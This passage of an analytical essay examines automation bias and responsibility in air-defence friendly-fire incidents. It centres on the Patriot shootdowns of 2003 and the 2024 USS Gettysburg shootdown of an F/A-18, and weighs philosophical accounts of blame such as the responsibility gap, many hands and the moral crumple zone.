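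NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the findings, which say the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". The launch followed. Hawley's account explains how the order led to a launch. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either didn't know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets, was killed.

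If Hawley is right, nobody meant to fire at that moment. The director wanted to get ready, the launchers became ready, and the software engaged the track because nothing was preventing it any longer. Hawley also thinks that electromagnetic interference with the radar created a false track, and that the interceptor's seeker searched for a missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18. According to Central Command's summary, the operators mistook the jet itself for a missile. On either account, the second battery's report was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the same kind of fault could have misled both batteries.

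The standby arrangement was meant to add a human decision about firing, but the person decides only whether to ready the launchers, not whether to engage the target. Readying a launcher is a decision to fire only if the person giving the order knows that the software will then fire without further orders. The Navy's Fire Inhibit Switch could have the same weakness if a crew turned the key while a rule for automatic firing was active. This is a good reason for the Navy's other precaution, writing doctrine statements that cover the steps before launch but not the launch itself.

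There was hardly any time to take the order back. White's father, who had spoken to Navy officials, said the missiles reached the jet in less than 10 seconds. An Army board still found that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement while the missiles were in flight. Hawley calls that finding hindsight.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The order protected friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so in Hawley's view it took Patriot out of the fight, though luckily no more missiles came.

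Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to endanger a friendly aircraft. Counting the two friendly aircraft it also engaged, a crew that trusted the system every time would have been right in 9 engagements out of 11. The board described the operating protocol as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

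### Two services with similar machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish between failing to act because the machine gave no alert and acting on the machine's wrong advice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the second mistake.

They argue that an organisation can instil this bias in its crews or train them to resist it. They compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis because the two systems have similar capabilities.

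| | Patriot, US Army | Aegis, US Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Software picks out threats and a person fires | semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" doctrine |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | automatic mode | "Auto-Special" doctrine |
| Practice | guidance from 2002 made automatic the default | several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, even with automatic functions on |
| Training | critics said it relied on rote drills | a 1991 manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty |

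The comparison makes it plausible that the Navy's habits leave more room for refusal. It can't show how much more, because the services face different threats and the evidence about mistakes comes from a handful of accidents. Sailors who distrust a machine may also still be quick to shoot. Under the Navy manual, they are to get as many air units as possible on a contact that gives no IFF reply, but if time is short and no correct reply comes, they must assume it is an enemy. A sailor who thoroughly distrusts the equipment could follow these instructions and still recommend firing at an airliner with a dead transponder.

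The Navy's preference for human decisions hasn't prevented mistaken shots either. Kahn and colleagues discuss USS Vincennes, whose crew misread correct data from Aegis. A month after their study came out, USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighters over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* places both launches between 11.25 and 11.26 at night and quotes the investigation's finding that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* links the mistake partly to the strain of Red Sea deployments on people in combat information centres. A crew that has been on alert for weeks may use the same 55 seconds less effectively than a rested one.

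Crews from other countries make such mistakes too. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es during Iranian attacks in March 2026. All six airmen survived. It doesn't give a cause or name the weapon, so it isn't evidence for or against automation.

Hawley considers crew training more important than the system's operating mode. An automated system with an inadequately trained crew, he writes, is in effect fully automated, whatever mode is selected. He came to doubt that even good training is enough, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

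The Army has since taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in operational tests of later software, particularly when a test departed from its script and crews met something they hadn't trained for. He gives no rates, including for how often crews caught errors, but the tests suggest that telling crews to be sceptical isn't enough to make them reject a wrong classification in an unfamiliar situation.

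### What naval officers do with the time they have

The US Navy began its own research into the problem after two disasters with opposite causes. In 1987 the captain of USS Stark held fire because he didn't believe that an approaching aircraft was a threat, and dozens of his sailors died. A year later the captain of Vincennes fired at an airliner. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, describe the resulting programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. (This is Susan Hutchins of the Naval Postgraduate School, not the Edwin Hutchins who studied navigation teams.)

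The programme drew on a 1993 study in which Kaempf, Wolf and Miller examined the command-level decisions that officers on Aegis cruisers made in 14 real incidents. They identified 183 decisions, of which 103 were judgements about what was going on. Officers made about 87 per cent of those judgements by matching the situation's features to something familiar, and the rest by building a story to explain the facts. The other 80 were decisions about what to do. Officers recognised a suitable action in 95 per cent of these, and generated and compared several options in only 5 per cent.

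This makes refusal harder than it sounds. An officer who recognises an attack usually knows at once what to do, without weighing firing against holding fire. If a label on the screen identifies the attack for the officer, it may also prompt the response. To refuse, the officer has to notice that something doesn't fit.

Displays can make it harder to notice that a contact is descending. Susan Hutchins and colleagues give the example of a contact that was at 14,000 feet a minute ago and is now at 10,000. On the consoles of the time, an officer moving between three or four contacts had to remember the first altitude and subtract. Hutchins and her colleagues designed a display that drew each contact's recent history, so that a descent would be obvious at a glance.

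To see how officers managed without it, the programme put six pairs of officers, each a captain and a tactical action officer, through four simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes. Serving Navy personnel played the rest of the team, and each scenario contained 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention. The researchers found signs that limited memory and divided attention were affecting decisions. With only 12 officers, the experiment was too small to show how common such lapses are. The researchers deliberately made the scenarios ambiguous, which is realistic but makes it hard to score a refusal as right or wrong.

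More time would help with only some of this. The crew of Vincennes had 3 minutes and 40 seconds to decide, about four times what the ship's radar allows against the slower missile in the table above, but they spent some of that time telling one another a false altitude for the aircraft.

The 14 incidents also show that officers rarely have to choose only between firing and refusing. Of the 80 decisions about what to do, the officers meant only 20 to be final. They made 14 to get more information, 22 to manage their resources and 24 to improve their tactical position. An officer who doubts a track can call it by radio, turn the ship or ask another crew what they have seen, and still fire afterwards. An officer with 470 seconds has time to try several of these before firing, but one with 12 seconds doesn't, so waiting probably amounts to refusing.

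## Who is responsible for a mistaken shot

An officer who keeps waiting may lose the ship, so some officers will fire at a contact that turns out to be friendly. If the firing ship's officers decide, whoever gave permission should answer for the mistake. Under the other views, responsibility falls on people farther away, such as whoever wrote an identification rule, the engineers who laid out the display, or a whole battle group that let a warning get lost. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter, and this is a good case for comparing the views because the Navy investigated it at length and found fault at almost every level.

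### Three friendly jets over the Red Sea

In December 2024 Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's strike group was fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships. Gettysburg had deployed as the group's air and missile defence commander, according to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025). Its captain, Justin Hodges, was therefore responsible for the air defence of the whole group as well as for his own ship.

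He had little practice with these ships. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned joint exercise from ten days to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg took no part in planning the group's air strikes on Yemen on the night of 21 December. Members of the watch team in its combat information centre didn't understand when the strike would happen or how the aircraft would return.

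The Houthis hit back sooner than the Americans expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt incoming drones and missiles, and Air Force Times reports that Hodges was surprised enough to call his superiors about it. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an official who said the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

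The crew had several ways to recognise the returning jets, but The War Zone and Air Force Times describe problems with nearly all of them.

| Way to recognise a friendly jet | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Link 16, over which aircraft report their own position and identity | worked poorly for weeks, and failed for about three hours earlier that night |
| IFF | failed intermittently; replies went stale or didn't correlate with CEC |
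| The cruiser's own radar | covered less of the sky while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
| The E-2D radar aircraft overhead | had trouble with its radar |
| The plan for the jets' return | the watch team didn't understand it |
| Voice radio | some calls went unacknowledged, and the carrier and cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information |

The watch in the combat information centre also changed while the jets were returning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators didn't know that the IFF was malfunctioning, so they saw the jets as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have shown that they were friendly. Observers on the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The team concluded that the contacts were cruise missiles.

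In the early hours of 22 December, local time, Gettysburg fired at an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets. The jet's two airmen saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers picked them up. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18. That crew used their afterburners to get away, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

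On the carrier, the first sign of trouble came when the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. Then somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight for the admiral, did not order a stop for almost five minutes.

That silence was a serious failure, but it didn't cause the shootdown. According to Air Force Times, the first report of the engagement and both launches came within about a minute of each other, so even a very quick order would probably have been too late for the first jet, though it might have prevented the second launch. The longer delay mattered most for the third jet, because the cruiser could still have fired at it.

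### A wrong decision that others could have prevented

The investigators judged Hodges's decision to shoot wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. The War Zone quotes them as calling it "neither responsible nor prudent", while Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* and other outlets print "reasonable" instead of "responsible". The difference is small, though "reasonable" is more plainly a verdict on the choice itself. In the same sentence, the investigators found that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented the engagement.

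These two findings are compatible. If a doctor writes a prescription carelessly and a pharmacist misreads it, both have made a mistake. It is harder to say how much Hodges could have known.

An invented example shows why the IFF fault matters. Suppose that one in five unknown contacts is a missile and the rest are friendly jets. Missiles never answer IFF. If the equipment works, a friendly jet fails to answer only once in 100 queries, so silence raises the chance that the contact is a missile from 20 per cent to about 96 per cent. If the equipment is faulty and misses half of all friendly replies, silence raises it only to about 33 per cent. An officer who doesn't know about the fault will think the contact is almost certainly a missile when it is more likely to be a friendly jet.

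Responsibility for the shot depends partly on who should have known about the fault and told the watch. Investigators found that Hodges had "the ability to have understood and mitigated" both the faulty equipment and the crew's lack of proficiency, so some of his fault dates from days or weeks before the launch. But they also found that people had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and Navy officials later said that the IFF software problem was "across the board", not confined to one cruiser. A captain can't repair the fleet's software, though he can warn the watch that a missing reply proves little and insist on a radio call before firing. The Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis after the incident.

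Senior officers accepted some of the fault. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the strike group. Breaking Defense reports that investigators found fault throughout the chain of command, including too much reliance on the ship's technology, but blamed Hodges most.

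### Whether the network supplied the target

None of the public accounts shows that Gettysburg fired using another platform's sensor data, a method called engage on remote. Its own radar had recovered full coverage shortly before the engagements, and the jets were close to the carrier. The case is therefore evidence about how a group shares identification and supervises its ships, but not about engage on remote.

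CEC may not have been working that night. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, claimed in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that CEC was down, that the ship had failed to report it, and that a working CEC would have identified the jet. He wrote in February 2025, before the Navy released its findings, and relied on people he didn't name. The published excerpts list IFF failing to correlate with CEC among the ship's recurring problems, which confirms trouble between the two systems but not that CEC was down when the ship fired. Eyer also seems too confident that CEC would have provided the jet's "exact identity", since CEC shares only radar and IFF data. It could still have helped if another ship had received a good IFF reply.

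If some of Eyer's other details are right, three people had the right information about the jet, but it either didn't reach the captain or didn't persuade him. He wrote that an operator on Gettysburg had received a correct encrypted IFF reply from the jet before the ship cut its radar coverage for the helicopter. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the computer. Somebody on the carrier said over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough.

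The friendly-fire incidents of 2026 do not provide a better test either. Three F-15Es were lost over Kuwait. Air Data News cites press reports of preliminary assessments that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired all three missiles, while New Lines Magazine considers a Patriot battery the more likely cause. No official finding appears to have settled the matter. On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to the Central Command statement in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Unless the targeting aircraft was relying on a ship's data, that case has little to do with naval air defence.

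### What a commander answers for

"Command responsibility" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the law of war, it makes commanders criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. A prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over those subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

This doctrine hardly applies to Gettysburg. Nobody on the cruiser meant to attack a friendly jet, so there was no war crime by a subordinate for Hodges to prevent. The doctrine would apply even less to a software error, because a program that mislabels an airliner isn't a subordinate committing a crime.

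The second meaning comes from naval practice and is much broader. US Navy Regulations describe a captain's responsibility for the ship as "absolute", and captains who delegate a task remain responsible for how it turns out. This rule is useful because it gives captains a strong motive to ask whether the IFF works, and because no one can end an inquiry by showing that the captain delegated the matter.

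In a network, though, the captain may have to answer for things that other ships control. In the hypothetical airliner case, the cruiser's captain has no authority over the operator on the carrier who entered the identification rule. Liability under the legal doctrine depends on effective control, so the captain wouldn't be liable for the operator's conduct, but under the naval rule the captain would still have to answer for firing the missile.

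Hodges was in an unusual position because he also commanded the group's air defence. The naval rule covered his ship, and his second job gave him some say over the plans and procedures meant to protect the returning jets. Air Force Times reports that the air wing's defence briefing never got full approval from the air and missile defence commander and didn't reach every unit. That makes it fairer to blame him for confusion outside his own ship. But combining the jobs also left the group with fewer checks, because a separate air defence commander might have intervened when the captain was about to fire at the wrong aircraft. On Gettysburg, the next person who could forbid the shot under command by negation was the admiral or the battle watch captain, and they share responsibility for how they used that power.

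### When nobody had enough control

Some philosophers think automation can leave nobody responsible. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. He started from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. A machine that keeps learning may change the rules it follows after it leaves the factory. Neither its makers nor its operators can then predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame them.

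Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He considered three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could choose wrong targets. The commander who sent it out didn't choose the target. The machine can't suffer, so it can't be punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because fighting justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for deaths in war.

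One reply is that commanders who knowingly use an unpredictable weapon accept responsibility for the risk, much as someone who lights a bonfire on a windy day is responsible if it spreads. This is persuasive when the commander knows how unpredictable the weapon is, but less so if its suppliers kept that from the commander.

The responsibility gap that Matthias described did not arise with Gettysburg, because Aegis and CEC, according to their published designs, follow rules that people wrote, and engineers could find the IFF faults and fix them. Sparrow's point about warnings is more relevant. He thought that programmers who disclose a weapon's limits pass responsibility to its users. If Eyer is right, the Navy's engineering command delivered the cruiser's software with significant faults in handling IFF, Link 16 and electronic warfare messages, and did not tell the crew. By Sparrow's reasoning,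 much of the responsibility for those faults would have stayed with the people who released the software.

A responsibility gap could arise if navies leave target identification to AI agents like those Davidovic describes, which revise their own sub-goals and draw on past engagements. An investigator might then find no one who could have foreseen the error. When a system follows fixed rules, an investigator is more likely to find too many people who could have foreseen it than too few.

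### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a government's action, it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which ignores what that person did. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, which lets individuals escape responsibility.

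Thompson wanted to judge each official separately, by asking whether the person's acts or omissions contributed to the result and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Ignorance excuses people only if they couldn't reasonably have been expected to know better. It is also a poor excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. Applied to Gettysburg, his approach gives something like this:

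| Person | Contribution | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | decided to fire | misunderstood the situation, but investigators thought he could have understood the faults beforehand |
| Watch team | took the jets for missiles and didn't challenge the decision firmly enough | didn't know the IFF was faulty, but had other signs that the jets were friendly |
| Battle watch captain | gave no order to stop for almost five minutes | reports of possible friendly fire were spreading |
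| Fleet commander | misjudged how risky it was to use the group in this state | admits that he failed to assess the risk properly |
| Officials who released the software | supplied faulty IFF software | disputed; Eyer suggests they knew, while Navy officials describe discovering the problem later |

The captain contributed most to the mistake, because the missiles would not have been fired if he had refused. But the table also shows why his order is not a sufficient explanation. A new captain with the same software, untrained team and lack of joint practice could easily make the same mistake.

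Thompson's questions become harder to answer in a network with engage on remote, because many of the people who contributed to a shot may never learn that they did. A sailor who let a label stand might not hear that another ship later fired because of it. A log of who set each label, and on what evidence, would let investigators ask that sailor what they knew at the time. Without a log, investigators are likely to go to the officer who authorised the launch, because that officer's decision is the easiest to find.

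Thompson's approach doesn't rule out holding the organisation to account too. If a battle group can count as an agent, it can also have faults that belong to no single member, such as its ships' lack of practice together. Punishing one sailor wouldn't correct that. The Navy's 15 new training initiatives and its spending on Aegis are a better response to such failures, but they don't settle who is to blame, which the airmen wanted to know. Some of the airmen's accounts reached social media, and investigators attributed this to anger that nobody was acting to prevent a repeat and an apparent "lack of accountability".

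### The nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, worries that organisations will find someone to blame too easily. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the human nearest to it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

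Some evidence suggests that Hodges was in such a position. The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning subordinates didn't speak up strongly enough. It doesn't mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis. Someone who read only that summary would assume the equipment had worked and blame the crew.

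The Navy blacked out the names of those responsible and any punishments in its report. This gave the cruiser's captain little protection, because a cruiser's captain is a public figure, but the battle watch captain and the software officials remain anonymous. Eyer recalls that surface fleet staff used to talk of "the sacrificial captain", whose removal prevents awkward questions about everybody else. As a former cruiser captain, Eyer may sympathise with Hodges more than most people would, but he also attributed much of the human error to the ship's crew.

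Other facts fit Elish's idea less well. Officials told reporters about the software faults on the day they released the findings, which suggests they were not trying to protect the system's reputation. Hodges also had far more control than the typical operator Elish describes. He commanded the ship and the group's air defence, had contrary evidence aboard, and could have held fire. The investigators' criticism of his decision seems fair, but the public summary leaves out the equipment, which makes his crew look more to blame than they were.

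The idea fits an invented engage-on-remote case much better. In it, a tactical action officer has 12 seconds to respond to a track below the ship's horizon. Another ship's radar supplied the track, and a rule from the carrier labelled it hostile. The officer approves the shot, and the target turns out to be a friendly jet. An inquiry could truthfully report that the officer authorised the launch, yet barely mention the people who had more influence over the result and much more time to think.

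### What blame shows about who decided

A captain whom the Navy blames for a mistaken shot may not have decided to fire it, because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with an imaginary sea captain. The captain is responsible for his passengers' safety because that is his job, even while he is asleep in his cabin. When he gets drunk and loses the ship, he is responsible for the loss because he caused it. A court may later hold him responsible, meaning that he is liable to punishment.

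The Navy has held a captain responsible for a collision that happened while he was asleep. In 2017 a cargo ship hit the destroyer USS Fitzgerald and seven sailors died. ProPublica describes how the captain, Bryce Benson, woke up trapped in his wrecked cabin. He may have prepared his crew poorly, but he didn't choose the course that led to the crash. The Navy still prosecuted him, and it censured him even after dropping the charges.

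A navy can punish a captain for a fatal shot he didn't choose to fire, but the opposite happened with USS Vincennes. Captain Rogers plainly authorised the shot, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

It isn't even clear whether the Navy dismissed Hodges. He handed over command on 30 January 2025, and the U.S. Navy account of the ceremony mentions no fault. The word "relieved" can be confusing here because naval officers use it for any handover as well as for a dismissal. The Washington Times notes that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report doesn't show whether the Navy removed him for cause. Truman's captain, by contrast, lost his command within days of his ship's collision with a merchant vessel in February 2025, and the Navy said publicly that it had lost confidence in him. If navies assigned blame strictly by office, the two captains would probably have been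 treated more similarly in public.

The reasons in the Gettysburg report are better evidence that Hodges decided than any penalty would be. Besides noting that he was in command, investigators compared his choice with the information available to him and concluded that he should have chosen differently. That conclusion makes sense only if his judgment could have changed what the ship did. It also counts against the view that human approval has become nominal, at least on that ship that night, because the problem was a bad decision rather than a missing one.

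An inquiry into an engage-on-remote shot might not be able to give such reasons. Under the naval rule, the captain would answer for the missile in any case. To find out whether the captain had also decided to engage, investigators would need to establish which checks there was time to make and whether any of them could have raised a doubt about the track. If the only contrary evidence was aboard the radar aircraft and nobody had passed it on, the captain could be responsible for the ship without being at fault for the choice of target.
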